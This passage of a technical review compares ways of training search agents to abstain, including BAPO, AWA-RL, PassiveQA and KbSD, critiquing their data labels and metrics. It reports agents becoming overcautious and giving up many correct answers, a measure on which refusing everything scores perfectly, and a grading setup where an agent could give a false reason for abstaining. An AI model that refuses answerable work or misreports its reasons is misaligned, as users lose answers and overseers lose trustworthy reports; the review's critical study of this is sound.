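1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%

In one pass through the data, only about 24 of the 1,500 groups would include an abstention to reward, compared with about 1,220 if the abstention rate were 10%.

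This explanation is an inference that Zhang and colleagues don't test, and their fixed-reward runs show that it is incomplete. With a reward of 0.2 for every abstention, the cold-started agent reached an abstention rate of 23.9%, so it must have abstained sometimes during training. The standard reward favored abstention less often, because an abstention could earn something only on an unanswerable question. On an ordinary question, it scored the same as a wrong answer and counted against the agent if another rollout was correct.

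BAPO provides closer support, since a model that stopped abstaining early in training didn't start again once the reward came on.

Despite the 1.8% figure, the cold-started agent may still have learned something from the unanswerable questions. An agent that had learned to abstain on exactly those questions would also abstain rarely on a test where every question has an answer. The slight rise in accuracy fits that possibility, although it could be chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agent ignored the unanswerable questions, but their published scores don't include the separate test on such questions that would settle the matter.

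### Abstentions written by a stronger model

When a stronger model writes the training examples, an abstention label shows only that the stronger model abstained. It may have abstained too soon, and its limits differ from those of the student model being trained. The student could also learn superficial patterns, such as abstaining after a certain number of searches.

Zhang and colleagues replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of their fine-tuning data with trajectories in which gpt-oss-120b abstained.

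| Abstaining trajectories | Accuracy | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.0% | 0.0% | 53.0% |
| 10% | 52.5% | 10.9% | 59.3% |
| 20% | 51.2% | 13.1% | 59.5% |
| 30% | 50.5% | 10.7% | 57.0% |

The researchers count this as a failure because tripling the share of abstaining examples didn't make the agent abstain more. But the 10% mixture was worthwhile, since the agent gave about ten fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and only 0.5 fewer correct ones. AWA-RL still did better at almost the same accuracy, with 66.2% precision in the cold-start run that the researchers prefer.

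Abstention rates differed widely between question sets. With the 10% mixture, the agent abstained on 22.8% of questions from 2WikiMultihopQA but only 5.8% from MuSiQue, even though MuSiQue was much harder for it. So its abstention rate didn't simply rise with its chance of being wrong. This may be because failed searches on 2WikiMultihopQA return obviously useless passages, while those on MuSiQue return passages that look relevant but don't contain the answer.

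Fine-tuning on these trajectories might also fix the cold-start problem, because an agent that already abstains on about a tenth of questions would give reinforcement learning many more abstentions to reward. Zhang and colleagues report no run that combines this fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

### Keeping the model's own abstentions

Examples can also come from the model being trained. Liu and colleagues use this approach, called rejection-sampled fine-tuning, as a baseline for BAPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct attempted each of 5,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA eight times, with a prompt that allowed it to say it didn't know. The researchers kept the correct attempts at each question. If there were none but the model had abstained, they kept an abstention. They then fine-tuned the model on the attempts they had kept, for three passes through the data.

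The label means that this model failed on all eight attempts with this tool. The search results may still have contained the evidence. The town-hall agent could misread the dictionary entry seven times and give up once, and the abstention would become a training example. Because only unsolved questions produce examples of abstaining, the agent could learn to abstain on anything that looks difficult.

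The next table compares the fine-tuned model with the original under the same kind of prompt.

| Question set | Accuracy, prompt only | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Precision, prompt only | Precision, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 52.5% | 24.5% | 62.1% | 68.0% |
| MuSiQue | 21.0% | 11.0% | 30.0% | 36.6% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 35.5% | 14.5% | 45.5% | 48.2% |
| Bamboogle | 47.2% | 36.8% | 50.8% | 56.0% |

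These figures imply that abstention rose from about 20% to about 62% of the 725 test questions. The fine-tuned model gave about 175 fewer wrong answers and 130 fewer correct ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least three-quarters as much harm as a correct one does good. Compared with a prompt that doesn't invite abstention, the average loss of accuracy over the four test sets is 19.5 points. The 27-point loss that Liu and colleagues cite is for HotpotQA alone.

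How the researchers select training examples may explain part of the damage. When a question has a correct attempt, they discard any abstentions on it, so the model never learns that those abstentions were mistakes. Reinforcement learning would make such abstentions less likely. A large share of abstentions in the training data could also, by itself, make the model too cautious.

### Answer, ask or abstain

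Some datasets already contain questions that a document doesn't answer. In *PassiveQA*, Baidya (2026) combined four datasets to train Mistral-7B-Instruct to choose between answering, asking the user for a missing detail, and abstaining. The model, which isn't a multi-step search agent, reads the question with facts from a graph that a program extracted from the documents. It then chooses an action for another component to carry out.

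Many of the abstention labels come from people who had the relevant text. For example, ContractNLI records whether each of 423 confidentiality agreements mentions each of 17 kinds of clause. A "not mentioned" label is good evidence that the answer is missing from that contract. But the same 17 questions recur across contracts, and the label for the one about reverse engineering is "not mentioned" 85.8% of the time. A model could do well on that question by abstaining whenever it sees the words "reverse engineering". It could also learn to recognize HotpotQA questions and always answer them, because they all have the label "answer".

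Baidya trained the model on 9,000 examples for two epochs and tested it on 5,218. The main score is macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the three actions (answering, asking and abstaining) and averages the results. The model scored 55.6%, compared with 35.3% for the best system that used prompts and rules without fine-tuning. It abstained on 58.1% of the questions that called for abstaining, compared with 13.3% for that system. Its F1 was 71.2% for answering, 63.4% for abstaining and only 32.6% for asking.

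The comparison isn't direct, because Baidya used a different set of 900 questions to score the systems without fine-tuning. *PassiveQA* also says the fine-tuned model cut the hallucination rate from 42.7% to 33.8%, but its detailed results give 33.8% as the rate for the best system without fine-tuning.

A more serious problem is that the correct label helped determine the model's input. The input includes a list of missing details. GPT-4o-mini wrote this list for most of the data, with instructions to leave it empty whenever the right action was to answer. The program also removed markers of missing information from the graph facts for questions labelled "answer", and added them for questions labelled "ask". The test questions went through the same process. With a real user's question, nobody would know the right action in advance, so these clues wouldn't be available.

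Filtering also makes abstaining look safer than it is. Baidya discarded 14,386 answerable examples, nearly half of those in the data, because the graph contained nothing relevant to them. The model learned to abstain when the graph is empty. In use, it would probably abstain on many questions like the discarded ones, but the test can't measure that loss.

The opposite mistake happens when the graph has facts about the subject but not the one needed. When asked for Iceland's GDP, the model had the fact that Iceland is in the North Atlantic and chose to answer, and the answering component made up a figure. Accuracy was also lower in conversations (25.6%) than on single questions (78.4%). Baidya attributes this to the model's 512-token input limit, which often cut off earlier turns.

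### Learning from a copy with hints

A reward at the end of a run doesn't show the agent how to reason its way to abstaining. Feng and colleagues therefore train the model to imitate a copy of itself that has extra information, a technique called self-distillation.

They first have the model answer each question several times without searching. If at least 60% of its answers are correct, they treat the answer as known. They also score the retrieved evidence and treat a score of at least 0.5 as adequate. The two results determine what the agent should do:

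| | Evidence adequate | Evidence inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer known | Combine memory and evidence | Answer from memory |
| Answer not known | Answer from the evidence | Refuse |

The copy receives these scores and the recommended behavior as a hint, and writes a full trajectory. The model learns to produce similar text without the hint. For example, if the model recalls "1909" in only two of ten attempts and the search results are poor, the recommended behavior is to refuse. The copy then inspects the results in writing and concludes "I don't know". Training also rewards the final answer and the recommended behavior, and penalizes refusing in the other three cases.

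This label takes account of the evidence, unlike the abstention rewards in BAPO and AWA-RL. It still doesn't show that the answer is missing from the source, since a poor query also produces poor results. The copy also has the conclusion before it writes its reasons, so the model could learn to write a convincing review of the evidence that has little to do with its decision.

Feng and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on nine question sets. They report one main measure:

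unreliability = 1 − (F1 + refusal rate)

Here F1 measures how closely answers match the reference. Compared with KbPO, average unreliability fell from 64.3% to 47.6% for the smaller model and from 58.0% to 41.2% for the larger one. KbPO is an earlier method that uses the same four cases but only rewards.

The measure can't show how many correct answers the agent gave up, because it scores a refusal the same as a correct answer. An agent that refused every question would score a perfect 0%. The tables don't separate accuracy from refusals, but the scores suggest that refusals account for much of the gain. The 3-billion-parameter model had an unreliability of 42.1% on MuSiQue and 64.4% on Natural Questions, although MuSiQue is usually the harder set. Feng and colleagues confirm that refusals rise substantially on MuSiQue, where every question has a reference answer.

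They also compared ways of learning from the copy, using the 3-billion-parameter model and five of the question sets. Average unreliability was 46.5% with the full method, which varies the training objective by case, 49.1% when the model imitated the copy's trajectories in the same way for all four cases, and 61.9% with rewards alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from the hinted examples rather than from tailoring the objective to each case. But the figures for rewards alone are identical to KbPO's, so they aren't separate evidence that the hints help.

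### New search tools and new kinds of missing answer

BAPO, AWA-RL and KbSD all use a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and a retriever from the E5 family in both training and testing. An agent could learn to recognize a failed search with that retriever but not with another tool, such as one that returns an empty list or a null result. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their local collection doesn't reproduce the noise and constant change of the web. PassiveQA likewise takes its training and test questions from the same four datasets.

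The studies include tests on question sets that the agents didn't train on. Zhang and colleagues trained on 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue and also tested on HotpotQA. Feng and colleagues trained on questions built from two sets and tested on seven others. These tests vary the questions but don't deliberately change why an answer is missing. An agent trained on questions with false premises, for example, might not abstain when the evidence has been deleted.

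KbSD's result on GAIA comes closest to such a test, since an agent searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia probably can't answer many of those tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model's unreliability was 41.7%, compared with 89.9% for Search-R1. Refusing may often have been the right response, but the score doesn't show whether the agent refused tasks it couldn't answer with its search tool or just tasks that looked hard.

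None of the four studies trains an agent to write a full report of a failed search. Zhang and colleagues' format is the closest, since the agent gives a short rationale and a list of citations along with "not enough information". The model that grades correctness receives only the answer, and the one that grades citations doesn't check the rationale, so an agent could give a false reason for abstaining and get the same reward.

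Deleting evidence would make such reports easier to check, because the developer knows which fact is missing. If only the date of Hallam's death is removed, a judge model could check that the report names that date, and nothing else, as missing. Asking the same question with the dictionary restored would show whether the agent had learned to abstain only when the evidence was gone.
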